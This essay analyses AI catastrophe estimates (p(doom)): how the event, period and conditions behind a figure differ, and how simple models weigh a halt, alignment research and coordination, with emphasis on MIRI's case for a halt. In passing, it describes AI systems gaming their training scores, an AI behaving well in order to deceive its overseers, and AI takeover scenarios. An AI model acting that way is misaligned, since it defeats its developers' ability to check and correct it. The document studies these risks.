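# Why the source of a high AI catastrophe estimate matters for choosing between halting and alignment research

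## What does a high catastrophe estimate measure?

A catastrophe estimate, often called p(doom) in the field, is a stated probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will kill humanity or permanently strip it of control over its own future. Researchers, company directors and forecasters now give such estimates in newspapers, public lectures and economic models. People cite them when arguing over whether to stop building more capable systems, put more effort into making those systems safe, or get companies and countries to agree on common rules. Whether a high estimate is a reason to stop depends on which outcomes and years the person was counting, and on what they assumed everyone else would do. It also depends on what made the estimate high, since two people can both say 80 percent and be worried about quite different things.

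### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given moment. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The worry is mostly about their successors, and above all about superintelligence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific, economic and military ones. The essay sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to prevent anyone from building such a system soon.

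Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, and on checking that they do. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, describes it in TIME's profile *Geoffrey Irving* as "making the machines do what we want". Checking is a large part of the work because developers train current systems partly by scoring their output, and a system can learn to get high scores in ways its developers never wanted. Good behaviour on a test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a system does what its developers intend.

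In this debate, a timeline is the time a person expects to pass before someone builds AI capable of causing a catastrophe. Timelines differ between people and change over time. Bensinger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and that they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades off. In a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

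A halt is a stop to building more capable frontier systems, and a pause is a halt meant to end. Neither requires anyone to switch off the systems already in use. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, propose a stopgap version that would require companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers, leaving none for training stronger ones. A pause may also end when a condition is met instead of on a set date. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counts halting a category of work until there is strong confidence in its safety as one form of slowing down, and notes that this might mean forever for an intrinsically unsafe system. Pacing is milder and means choosing how fast development proceeds, faster or slower as circumstances allow. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, favours it over a pause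 but complains that nobody has settled what it would mean in practice.

A halt is unilateral if one developer or country stops alone, and coordinated if all the leading ones stop together. Coordination more broadly includes any agreement or rule that changes what several developers or states do together, and it doesn't require a treaty with every country. Grace gives the example of the genetic manipulation of humans, which would presumably make a country more competitive. Countries barely pursue it, even though, as far as she knows, they have no explicit deal to avoid it.

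### One number, several questions

A person's p(doom) might be the chance of catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence. MIRI's position has this form. Bensinger and colleagues hold that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. They also hold that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. The two claims are consistent because the first applies only if someone builds superintelligence.

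The overall chance is a different quantity. Write B for the event that developers build superintelligence and C for catastrophe. Then

P(C) = P(C | B) × P(B) + P(C | not B) × P(not B),

where P(C | B) is the probability of catastrophe given that they build it. Take a person who puts that conditional probability at 90 percent and thinks it an even bet whether anyone ever builds the thing. Leaving aside AI catastrophes that do not need superintelligence, the overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent. Now take someone with exactly the same view of the danger who expects governments to impose a lasting halt, and who therefore gives only a 10 percent chance to B. This person reports 9 percent. A third person thinks superintelligence only half as likely to be fatal as not quite certain doom would suggest, say 50 percent, but is 90 percent sure that someone will build it, and arrives at 45 percent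 again.

So the overall number mixes a judgement about the technology with a forecast of politics, and nobody can separate the two from the number alone. As a campaign for a halt comes nearer to success, the campaigner's honest overall estimate falls, even though the conditional figure stays the same. An opponent can then quote the lower overall estimate as a sign that the danger was exaggerated.

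The chance of catastrophe if nobody changes course lies between these two. It assumes that developers build superintelligence at the present speed and with the present level of care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. This objection is fair against a bare percentage but much weaker against an estimate that specifies a course of action, since the probability can differ under another course.

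The period an estimate covers matters just as much. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe occurs if it has not already occurred. Hazards add up over time to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe over the period is 1 − e^(−H). At a steady 1 percent a month, H after a year is 0.12 and the probability is about 11 percent. The probability rises to about 30 percent after three years and about 70 percent after ten. Someone could truthfully give any of these three answers without changing their view of the risk. There is also little reason to expect a steady rate. Gan's calibration puts three quarters of the hazard in the last 3 months of an 18-month period, so a forecast covering only the first 15 months would miss three quarters of the hazard.

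Finally, people count different events. The mathematician Timothy Gowers considers only extinction in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Christiano usually discusses an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world and humans can no longer stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but one that killed nobody would still count.

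### What people currently say

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. This is an overall estimate that takes into account how humanity acts. He says our actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, which is not a prediction of when the deaths would occur. He also says the estimate is not precise. It reflects several basic disagreements that he does not expect anyone to resolve in time, and he wants a pause now regardless.

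Christiano has given several figures that are easy to confuse. Opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. He hopes the risk is lower than that because he hopes governments will slow development, but he considers it exceptionally high even then. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he told the same audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. That claim compares AI accidents with other causes of death, and since no single cause accounts for most deaths, it could be true even if the probability of dying in an AI accident were well under one half.

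A week later, Christiano told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly more than 10 percent if developers press on at full speed without precautions that would slow them. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives the 10 percent without the full-speed condition, which appears only in the article. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year also assumes that nobody slows down, so it should be combined with the full-speed takeover risk rather than the 10 percent. If a takeover in that year requires superintelligence, his estimates imply that superintelligence, if it arrived, would have a more than 30 percent chance of taking over, though he did not say how much more.

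The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published an estimate of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, well above Irving's even odds, and Gan uses it as an input. The estimate covers only the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which lasts 18 months in the group's worked example. The same example gives about 40 percent for a safety-case regime, under which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats these figures as judgements for a scenario rather than measurements, takes 75 percent as the top of a range, and also runs the model at 25 percent.

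*AI 2040*, also from the AI Futures Project, sets out Plan A, under which countries delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast discussion of the plan, report that its authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. In the formula, worlds with a Plan A therefore contribute at most 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points, to an overall estimate. The rest of the estimate depends on what one expects in the other 80 to 95 percent of cases.

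AI researchers as a group give much lower numbers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2023 and published the results in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent for the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within 100 years. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. *Misaligned Catastrophe*, an online scenario analysis, gives the same two figures for expert opinion. Other respondents were asked only about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI, and their median was 10 percent. A narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one that contains it, so a twofold difference between medians here is probably only an effect of wording. The researchers also answered before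 the advances that alarmed Christiano in 2026.

| Whose estimate | Event | Period | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | everyone dies | decided over 2–10 years | overall | about 50% |
| Christiano, in Wells | AI takeover | 3 years | fastest possible development | about 50% |
| Christiano, in Patel | AI takeover | 1 year | overall | nearer 10% than 1% |
| AI Futures Project, in Gan | catastrophic failure or loss of control | 18-month takeoff | full speed | 75% |
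| AI Futures Project, in Gan | the same | takeoff | safety-case regime | about 40% |
| Kokotajlo, in Rodriguez and Cox | total catastrophe | no date | Plan A happens | about 15% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | overall | median 5% |

Even one person's estimates can be hard to reconcile. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years is a reasonable figure to give governments, but also that he actually thinks the existential threat is above 50 percent. The second remark gives no time frame, which may explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

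### Three sources and three responses

Suppose three people agree on the event, the period and the condition, and each puts the probability of catastrophe at 80 percent, but for different reasons. The first thinks alignment is intractable, meaning that nobody will solve it with the effort and time likely to be available or, in a stronger version, that nobody can solve it at all. The second thinks it can be solved but expects dangerous systems to arrive first. This person's estimate depends a good deal on research productivity, which is how much a given period of alignment research lowers the risk. The third believes that adequate safety methods exist, or will exist in time, but doubts that developers will adopt them. Developers in a race may skip them for fear of falling behind, and the institutions that should require them may be too weak to do so.

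In this debate, a high catastrophe estimate can come from a technical problem that is too hard, a timeline that is too short, or competition and weak institutions that keep known safeguards out of use. People tend to combine these sources, and Christiano's 10 percent estimate partly reflects all three. In the interview with Patel, he did not give any single current approach to alignment better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He also thought superintelligence might be a year away, and worried that the laboratories' poor security would give slowing down serious drawbacks when it mattered.

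There are also three responses: halting frontier development, doing more alignment research, and coordinating developers and states. They overlap, since coordination can include a halt, but it can also cover much less, such as common safety tests. The value of each response depends on its marginal effect, meaning how much that action changes the probability of catastrophe. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, whether the probability started at 5 percent or at 90. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, whose new safety institute prompted the calculation, is working on a better mathematical theory of safety, though he readily admits that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term.

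## How can the same estimate support different actions?

In 2024 MIRI announced that it aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Seth Herd (2024), in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, tried to explain why MIRI would campaign for something it probably would not get. By his account, MIRI's leaders put the chance of doom at about 99 percent, well above most other people who think seriously about the subject, and at that level of risk a shutdown looks like the least hopeless plan. More generally, he wrote that if alignment is very hard, we must "Shut It Down or likely die", and if it is less difficult, we should mainly work hard on alignment. He worried that advocates of the two approaches would tell the public opposite things and cancel each other out.

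A commenter replied that the rule was not quite right. Someone with a high estimate could still think the present way of developing AI offers the best odds, because government involvement would make things worse. A person could also want governments to end the race despite having a low or moderate estimate, because that would reduce the risk further. The commenter saw p(doom) as one factor among many, including how bad the race is, how cautious companies are able and willing to be, and whether governments would come to understand and care about alignment. Herd conceded that the case for government intervention is a lot more complicated than p(doom), though he still wanted the field to agree on a strategy.

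Some people in the same discussion did not fit the rule. Another commenter, whose estimate was nowhere near 99 percent, favoured a globally enforced pause on scaling up AI, including hardware, and knew many others who did, some with estimates as low as 10 to 20 percent. Herd said he would support one too. One person's report about acquaintances doesn't show how common it is to combine a lower estimate with support for a pause, but the two are consistent. A further comment may explain why high estimates and support for a shutdown so often go together. According to that comment, people above 90 percent rarely become or remain alignment researchers because they tend to expect the research to be futile. If so, they avoid the research because of that expectation, and the high estimate only accompanies it.

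Herd's rule also leaves out the first reason he lists for why people disagree about the risk, which is human and social weakness. On Herd's reading, MIRI's leaders think that even if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, humanity would still have a very good chance of botching it through rivalry, haste and cut corners. An estimate that is high for that reason does not measure how hard alignment is, so neither half of the rule applies to it.

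### Judging an action by its marginal effect

What the commenter was after can be written as a difference. For an action a, the marginal effect is

Δ(a) = P(C without a) − P(C with a),

with C again standing for catastrophe. Between two actions of equal cost, the one with the larger Δ is the better choice. The starting risk is only the term P(C without a). It sets a limit, since nobody can take ten points off a 5 percent risk, but within that limit it leaves the size of Δ open. It also leaves the sign open, because an action can make things worse.

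Herd guessed that a ten-year delay might raise the chance of survival from 1 percent to 26 percent, or from 50 percent to 75 percent, though he insisted that nobody knows the real figures. By those numbers, someone who starts at 99 percent risk has as strong a reason to want the delay as someone who starts at 50 percent, because survival becomes 25 percentage points more likely in both cases.

A similar argument took place under *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a forum post whose writer doubted that the right list of safety projects would look much different at a risk of 1 percent than at 99 percent. A commenter called Dagon answered that even the most important risk is not automatically the best one to work on, since its importance has to be multiplied by the change one expects to make. The writer agreed, and added that cutting the risk from 10 percent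 to 1, or from 99 to 90, would make the expected value of the future ten times as large. That is true only of the second cut. If survival is worth V, going from 10 percent to 1 raises the expected value from 0.90V to 0.99V, a gain of one tenth, while going from 99 to 90 raises it from 0.01V to 0.10V. The absolute gain is 0.09V in both cases, and the absolute gain is what matters to someone deciding where to spend a fixed sum.

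Another commenter, who works on setting priorities, disagreed sharply. This person would have preferred broadly credible values for p(doom) to billions of dollars for risk reduction, partly because the values help determine whether an intervention does good or harm. For example, a company or government that races raises the chance of an accident but lowers the chance that somebody else gets the technology first and misuses it, so it needs to know how the two dangers compare. This is a fair point, and it fits the principle, because racing multiplies the chance of an accident and one needs the starting level to work out the change. Suppose racing doubles the chance of an accident and lowers the chance of an equally bad misuse by ten percentage points. If the chance of an accident starts at 2 percent, racing adds two points to it, which is less than the ten it removes from misuse. If the chance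 starts at 40 percent, racing adds forty points.

### Four ways to reach 80 percent

A small model shows how far apart the marginal effects can be when the starting risk is the same. It is an illustration with invented inputs, not a forecast. Suppose that somebody will build superintelligence in T years, and that catastrophe follows unless alignment is solvable, researchers have found the solution by then, and the builders use it. Then

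Risk = 1 − s × u × (1 − e^(−λT)).

Here, s is the chance that alignment is solvable, and u is the chance that developers adopt a solution if one exists. Research productivity, λ, is the yearly rate at which researchers find a solution if one exists. The chance that they still have not found it after T years is e^(−λT). This has the same form as the expression for a steady hazard, but the event that occurs at a steady rate is now a discovery, so time lowers the risk.

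In the little-time case, alignment is certainly solvable (s = 1) and developers will certainly use the solution (u = 1), but only one year remains. With λ = 0.223, researchers have a 20 percent chance of succeeding in that year, so the risk is e^(−0.223), or 80 percent. Doubling research productivity lowers the risk to e^(−0.446), or 64 percent. A five-year halt during which alignment research continues raises T from one year to six, which lowers the risk to e^(−1.338), or 26 percent.

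The slow-research case also has s = u = 1, but ten years remain and research is a tenth as productive, with λ = 0.0223, or about a 2.2 percent chance of success in any one year. Ten years of research at that rate again leaves an 80 percent risk. Doubling productivity lowers the risk to 64 percent, as before, but five extra years lower it only to 72 percent.

Now suppose alignment has only a one-in-five chance of being solvable, and λT is so large that researchers will almost certainly find a solution if one exists. More research or more time would not help, and the risk would stay at 80 percent. Never building superintelligence would avoid that risk. So would halting until someone finds a solution, provided people can recognise one, but that halt would never end if no solution exists.

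In the remaining case, alignment is solvable and researchers will find the answer in time, but developers have only a 20 percent chance of adopting it (u = 0.2). Extra research and a five-year halt again leave the risk at 80 percent. If coordination raises u to 0.6, for example through a common rule that removes the penalty for being careful, the risk halves to 40 percent.

| Case | s | u | λ per year | T | Risk at the start | Research productivity doubled | Five-year halt, research continuing | Adoption raised to 0.6 |
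|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little time | 1 | 1 | 0.223 | 1 year | 80% | 64% | 26% | – |
| Slow research | 1 | 1 | 0.0223 | 10 years | 80% | 64% | 72% | – |
| Probably unsolvable | 0.2 | 1 | λT large | λT large | 80% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Not adopted | 1 | 0.2 | λT large | λT large | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

A dash means that adoption is already certain, so there is nothing to raise. Never building takes the risk to zero in every row.

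The little-time and slow-research rows start from the same estimate because, when s and u are both 1, λ and T enter the formula only as a product, and 0.223 × 1 equals 0.0223 × 10. Someone who says the problem is too hard and someone who says there is too little time can therefore give the same estimate, and a reader can't tell from it which view they hold. But a year's delay lowers the risk by 16 percentage points when time is short and by less than 2 when research is slow. Halving the risk takes about three extra years in the first case and thirty-one in the second. A given percentage increase in research productivity lowers the risk equally in both cases, because it raises λT by the same percentage.

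Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has proposed a different question that would reveal these differences. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he would ask people for the minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction, with "nothing" as an acceptable answer. The post approves of the question but calls it noticeably harder to answer than p(doom). In the table, a person who thinks little time is left might ask for a halt of several years, while a person who expects developers to ignore a known solution would ask for a rule that makes them use it.

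The same pattern appears in a more detailed model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides growing computing power between customers, safety research and research on stronger models. He tests several rules for slowing development in ten versions of the model, each with different assumptions about how safety research works, and rescales the danger so that full speed always carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A cap on the monthly hazard lowers that probability by 74 percentage points in one version and raises it by 24 in another. Requiring companies to do their AI research with older models changes it by between a 36-point fall and a 12-point rise. A year's pause that moves computing power from capability research into safety research lowers it in all ten versions, by 21 to 68 points. These figures, like the rest of Gan's scenario, rest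 on judgements, but they all start from the same catastrophe estimate.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds research productivity constant, although better models may well make better research assistants. In the slow-research case, five extra years at the present rate reduce the risk from 80 percent to 72. If next year's models made safety research ten times as productive, the same five years would reduce it to 26. This is a reason to halt later, and Lifland and colleagues argue for slowing down near the end of the takeoff period. They argue that time is more valuable then because the risk of going too fast is higher and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance.

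How much this matters depends on whether early findings carry over to later systems. Gan compares starting dates for a 12-month pause spent partly on safety research. If research productivity is constant and old knowledge stays useful for new models, pausing immediately is best and cuts the risk from 75 percent to 15 percent. Pausing immediately is still best if productivity triples over the takeoff period. The best date moves substantially, to a little past month nine of eighteen, only if half of the early knowledge also goes out of date. Even then, waiting until that date cuts the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. In his scenario, then, improving models are a weak reason to postpone a pause.

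There is also danger in standing still, which the formula ignores by putting the whole risk at the moment when somebody builds superintelligence. Systems that already exist may be dangerous for every month they remain in use. Gan writes the value of a short pause, per month, as

v = mA − w.

Here m is the safety knowledge a month of research adds, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model running. At the start of his scenario, m is about 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so the first month of a pause saves about 0.117 of cumulative hazard. Near the end, the current model is dangerous and there is little hazard left to prevent. With the usual share of computing power devoted to safety research, v turns negative just before month 16.

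This changes the result for cases in which safety research is useless. In the four-case table, a halt then leaves the risk at 80 percent, but in Gan's model, slowing capability research can raise the risk. Holding capability research to a small share of computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by about five points, because the company spends longer at every level of capability. Making researchers use older models raises it by nearly 17 points, since most of the added time comes late, when the systems are most dangerous. An early pause still lowers the risk by nearly five points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company then passes through the dangerous levels faster. Gan warns that this result would not hold if the danger of each advance grew more than in proportion to its speed.

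During a delay, people also keep dying of causes unrelated to AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching now raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the probability that it kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy, and would fall to one in three if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

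Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety work lowers the risk. The table gives the delays he finds best when the risk starts at 80 percent. Safety progress is the share of the remaining risk that a year of work removes. In the right-hand column, people value a year of life 3 percent less for each year it lies in the future.

| Safety progress per year | Best delay, all years of life counted equally | Best delay, with 3% discounting |
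|---|---|---|
| None | launch at once | never launch |
| 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |
| 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |

In the top row, two people can agree that the risk is 80 percent and that no research will ever reduce it, yet a modest difference in how much they discount the distant future leads one to launch at once and the other never to launch. Where safety work is fast, the discount rate hardly matters.

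Bostrom's assumptions also complicate the comparison between little time and slow research. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying now (1 in 40) and m₁ the chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). If the risk of catastrophe falls at rate λ, waiting one more year is worthwhile as long as the risk is above

(m₀ − m₁) / (λ + m₀).

With λ = 0.223, as in the little-time case, that threshold is about 10 percent, and falling to it from 80 percent takes a little over nine years. With λ = 0.0223, the threshold is about 51 percent, and reaching it takes about twenty years. Research progresses faster in the little-time case, so a year of delay adds far more safety, but the best halt is also shorter because risk reaches the threshold sooner.

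People who give weight to future generations will see delay as much less harmful. One reader of Herd thought a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it improved the odds of alignment by even 0.1 percent. Herd answered that most people care vastly more about themselves, their children and their grandchildren than about later generations, and that for many of them ten years would make a real difference to their own chances of living to see the benefits.

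The four-case table also leaves out the chance that an action fails. A campaigner can raise the probability of a halt, and a funder can pay for more research, but neither is guaranteed to succeed. In the little-time case, the five-year halt reduces the risk by 54 points and doubled research reduces it by 16, so a campaign for the halt would be worth as much as the research programme if it had a little under a third of the programme's chance of success. In the slow-research case, the halt reduces the risk by only 8 points, and research would be better even if the halt were certain and the research had only slightly more than an even chance of working. MIRI admits that persuading governments will not be easy but considers it the most viable path. Herd saw almost no chance of humanity giving up the prize of powerful AI, though he thought people might slow it down. Some of the disagreement over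 halting is therefore about what governments will do, and it could remain even if both sides agreed on every entry in the table.

Finally, the formula assumes that a halt doesn't change the chance of adoption. But a halt that stops only careful developers can let careless ones take the lead. If a five-year halt in the little-time case cut the chance of adoption from certainty to one half, the risk would end at 63 percent instead of 26, about the same as with doubled research and no halt. If the chance fell below about 27 percent, the halt would do net harm. In the slow-research case that threshold is about 70 percent, because five extra years lower the risk so little. A halt could also raise the chance of adoption, since the inspectors and common rules set up to enforce it might remain after it ends. In the not-adopted case, that could help more than the delay itself.

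Herd had opposed slowing down because it might change who reaches advanced AI first and how many projects reach it at about the same time. He changed his mind partly because he expected a slowdown to keep developers working on agents built from language models, which he thinks will be the easiest kind of advanced AI to align. In the formula's terms, he expects a slowdown to raise λ or s as well as T.

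Research can change developers' behaviour too. Binder (2021) observes in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Better safety techniques make the gamble more attractive to them, so spreading those techniques may not always reduce the risk. The four-case table cannot show this effect, because in all four cases somebody builds superintelligence on schedule whatever the researchers find.

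## Does intractable alignment favour stopping?

For someone who thought alignment was probably unsolvable, the four-case model showed no benefit from doubling research or from a five-year halt. The sure remedy was never to build superintelligence. MIRI's leaders are about as pessimistic as anyone in the debate, yet they want a halt that eventually ends. They can hold both views because they think alignment is beyond the people now attempting it, but not impossible.

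### Impossible, out of reach or slow

People who call alignment intractable may mean that nobody could ever make a superintelligence safe. They may mean that current researchers can't do it with current methods, though better-equipped people might. Or they may only mean that it is slow, and that current researchers would solve it in a few decades.

The three claims imply different benefits from a halt. The figures here use the formula from the four-case model and assume a 50-year halt, with developers certain to use any solution. If research is slow, with λ at 0.05 a year, the halt lowers the risk to 8 percent. If alignment is out of reach, with λ at 0.001, the halt leaves the risk at 95 percent, provided the same kind of people do the same kind of work throughout. But if the first 30 years produce researchers who raise λ to 0.1, the remaining 20 years lower the risk to 13 percent. If alignment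 is impossible, the risk is 100 percent however long the halt lasts.

Arguments that alignment is impossible come mostly from the theory of computation. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to alignment and concludes that no verifier can certify a fully general AI as safe over every possible input. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects similar results for neural networks, including Agarwal's result that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify alignment over an unlimited range of inputs.

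These theorems concern arbitrary systems, though, and developers choose which system to build. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers routinely write programs that provably stop. Similarly, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that the lack of a general test for alignment does not rule out building particular systems with a proof of alignment. Großmann also describes the results as worst cases, which do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify. The theorems do not settle whether any system can be both superintelligent and easy enough to verify.

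They also concern a much higher standard than Yudkowsky's. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website, he writes that he would accept a powerful AI that did its job with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for proof, and he says that nothing in his argument is about impossibility in principle. He thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

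Großmann does not infer a permanent ban either, and objects to MIRI's demand for a halt until alignment is solved because it cannot be solved once and for all. Human values change, AI may change them further, and systems that behave well individually can cause harm collectively, so safety remains a continuing task. If that is right, a halt until alignment is solved would never end. Whether anyone should want such a halt depends on how bad the remaining failures would be, since people can live with many small harms but not with extinction.

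A proof of impossibility in the strong sense would matter a great deal. A commenter on the forum post *What would we do if alignment were futile?* agreed with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that such a proof would be highly valuable, because it would be a reason to put more resources into banning dangerous AI. Another post, *The Control Problem*, compares alignment with David Hilbert's attempt to secure the foundations of mathematics, which Kurt Gödel upset after some thirty years. This comparison is a good reason to look for a proof, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

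### From difficulty to a halt

MIRI's case starts from the claim that alignment is out of reach. Its steps, drawn from Yudkowsky's essay, the website of his book with Nate Soares, and the strategy update that MIRI (2024) published, are roughly these:

1. Unless somebody stops them, developers will soon build AI far more capable than people.
2. Such an AI will not be benign by default. High intelligence can serve almost any goal, and most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without human interference.
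3. Developers get only one critical try. They can learn from the failures of weak systems, but the first failure of a system able to kill everyone is also the last.
4. They have limited time, because about two years after the leading developer can build such a system, several others will be able to as well.
5. Present researchers are not on course to succeed under these conditions, and could not reliably tell whether they had.
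6. An international halt is unlikely to save humanity, but every other known plan is less likely to.

Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to developers having only one critical try. They have to train a system while it is too weak to do much harm, then rely on its good behaviour carrying over once it is capable enough to kill them. He expects some problems to appear only near that level of capability, such as an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its overseers. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

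A halt gives researchers more time to solve alignment, but they still get only one try. Judging by history, he thinks either constraint alone would threaten humanity. MIRI's argument therefore works only if the halt produces something besides more years of the same research.

The claim that every other plan is worse than stopping depends on a comparison, and MIRI has changed its mind about how the options compare. Soares wrote at the end of 2020 that the alignment research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". Even so, MIRI continued to put much more hope in some technical solution than in a treaty. It made policy its priority in 2023, after ChatGPT had changed the public conversation. Yudkowsky's article calling for a shutdown was the most-read page on TIME's website for a week, and the Senate majority leader opened a forum by asking those present for their p(doom). MIRI's *April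 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes the change both to less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and to relatively more hope that governments would agree to stop. Pessimism about alignment had been compatible with research for years because a treaty looked even less likely.

In a footnote to the update, a MIRI colleague named Lisa disagreed, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the longer run, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and laboratories would probably achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

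In the discussion under the update, one defender of the strategy wrote that without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". A critic thought MIRI was overconfident about the difficulty but still considered a pause justified. The critic put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50 percent, and the chance of doom if alignment succeeds at about 50 percent too, counting any loss of most of the future's value as doom. That gives a total of about 75 percent, a third of which comes from worlds where alignment works.

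Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, compare four strategies in more detail in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In their preferred scenario, countries first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI projects worldwide, and later use it for a coordinated halt. In a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development elsewhere. Under a light-touch approach, private companies carry on much as they do now. Under a threat of sabotage, great powers hold AI back by threatening to attack each other's projects. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements.

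| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | low | low | low | medium |
| US national project | high | low | high | high |
| Light touch | high | high | medium | medium |
| Threat of sabotage | medium | low | high | medium |

The halt does at least as well as every alternative on all four risks. Someone who thinks alignment is easier than MIRI does could lower the ratings for loss of control and still prefer the halt because of the other three risks. But the table rates only a successful halt, with no row for one that collapses after a few years or that leading countries sign and then evade. Barnett and Scher say their most important assumptions are that a halt is politically and technically feasible. They list the difficulty of alignment separately, as another point on which readers may disagree.

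The forum post *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* takes their work to show that the halt depends on the fewest conditions. For comparison, it lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 safety plan to succeed. A footnote rightly adds that the probability of meeting all the conditions matters more than their number. If the conditions are independent, a plan with eight conditions at 90 percent each would have a 43 percent chance of success, while a halt that needed only political agreement and workable enforcement, at 50 percent each, would have a 25 percent chance.

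An off switch is easier to justify than a halt. Someone unsure whether alignment is intractable can still want governments to be able to stop AI development, and building that ability does not commit them to stopping now.

### What the halt is for

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. MIRI says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built it.

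In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe their favourite use of the time a halt would provide. They want to make some humans one or two steps more intelligent than Einstein or John von Neumann, then have many of them work on alignment for years or decades. They think today's researchers are bad at distinguishing a real solution from an attractive one, much as alchemists repeatedly fooled themselves into thinking they could make gold. Enhanced researchers might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting unworkable ideas to succeed, and they would also start with ordinary human motives. Yudkowsky and Soares call the plan very uncertain and want people to pursue other paths as well.

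Smarter people might help even if they never solved alignment. According to *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they might design better treaties and institutions, and faster medical progress would weaken the case for rushing towards superhuman AI.

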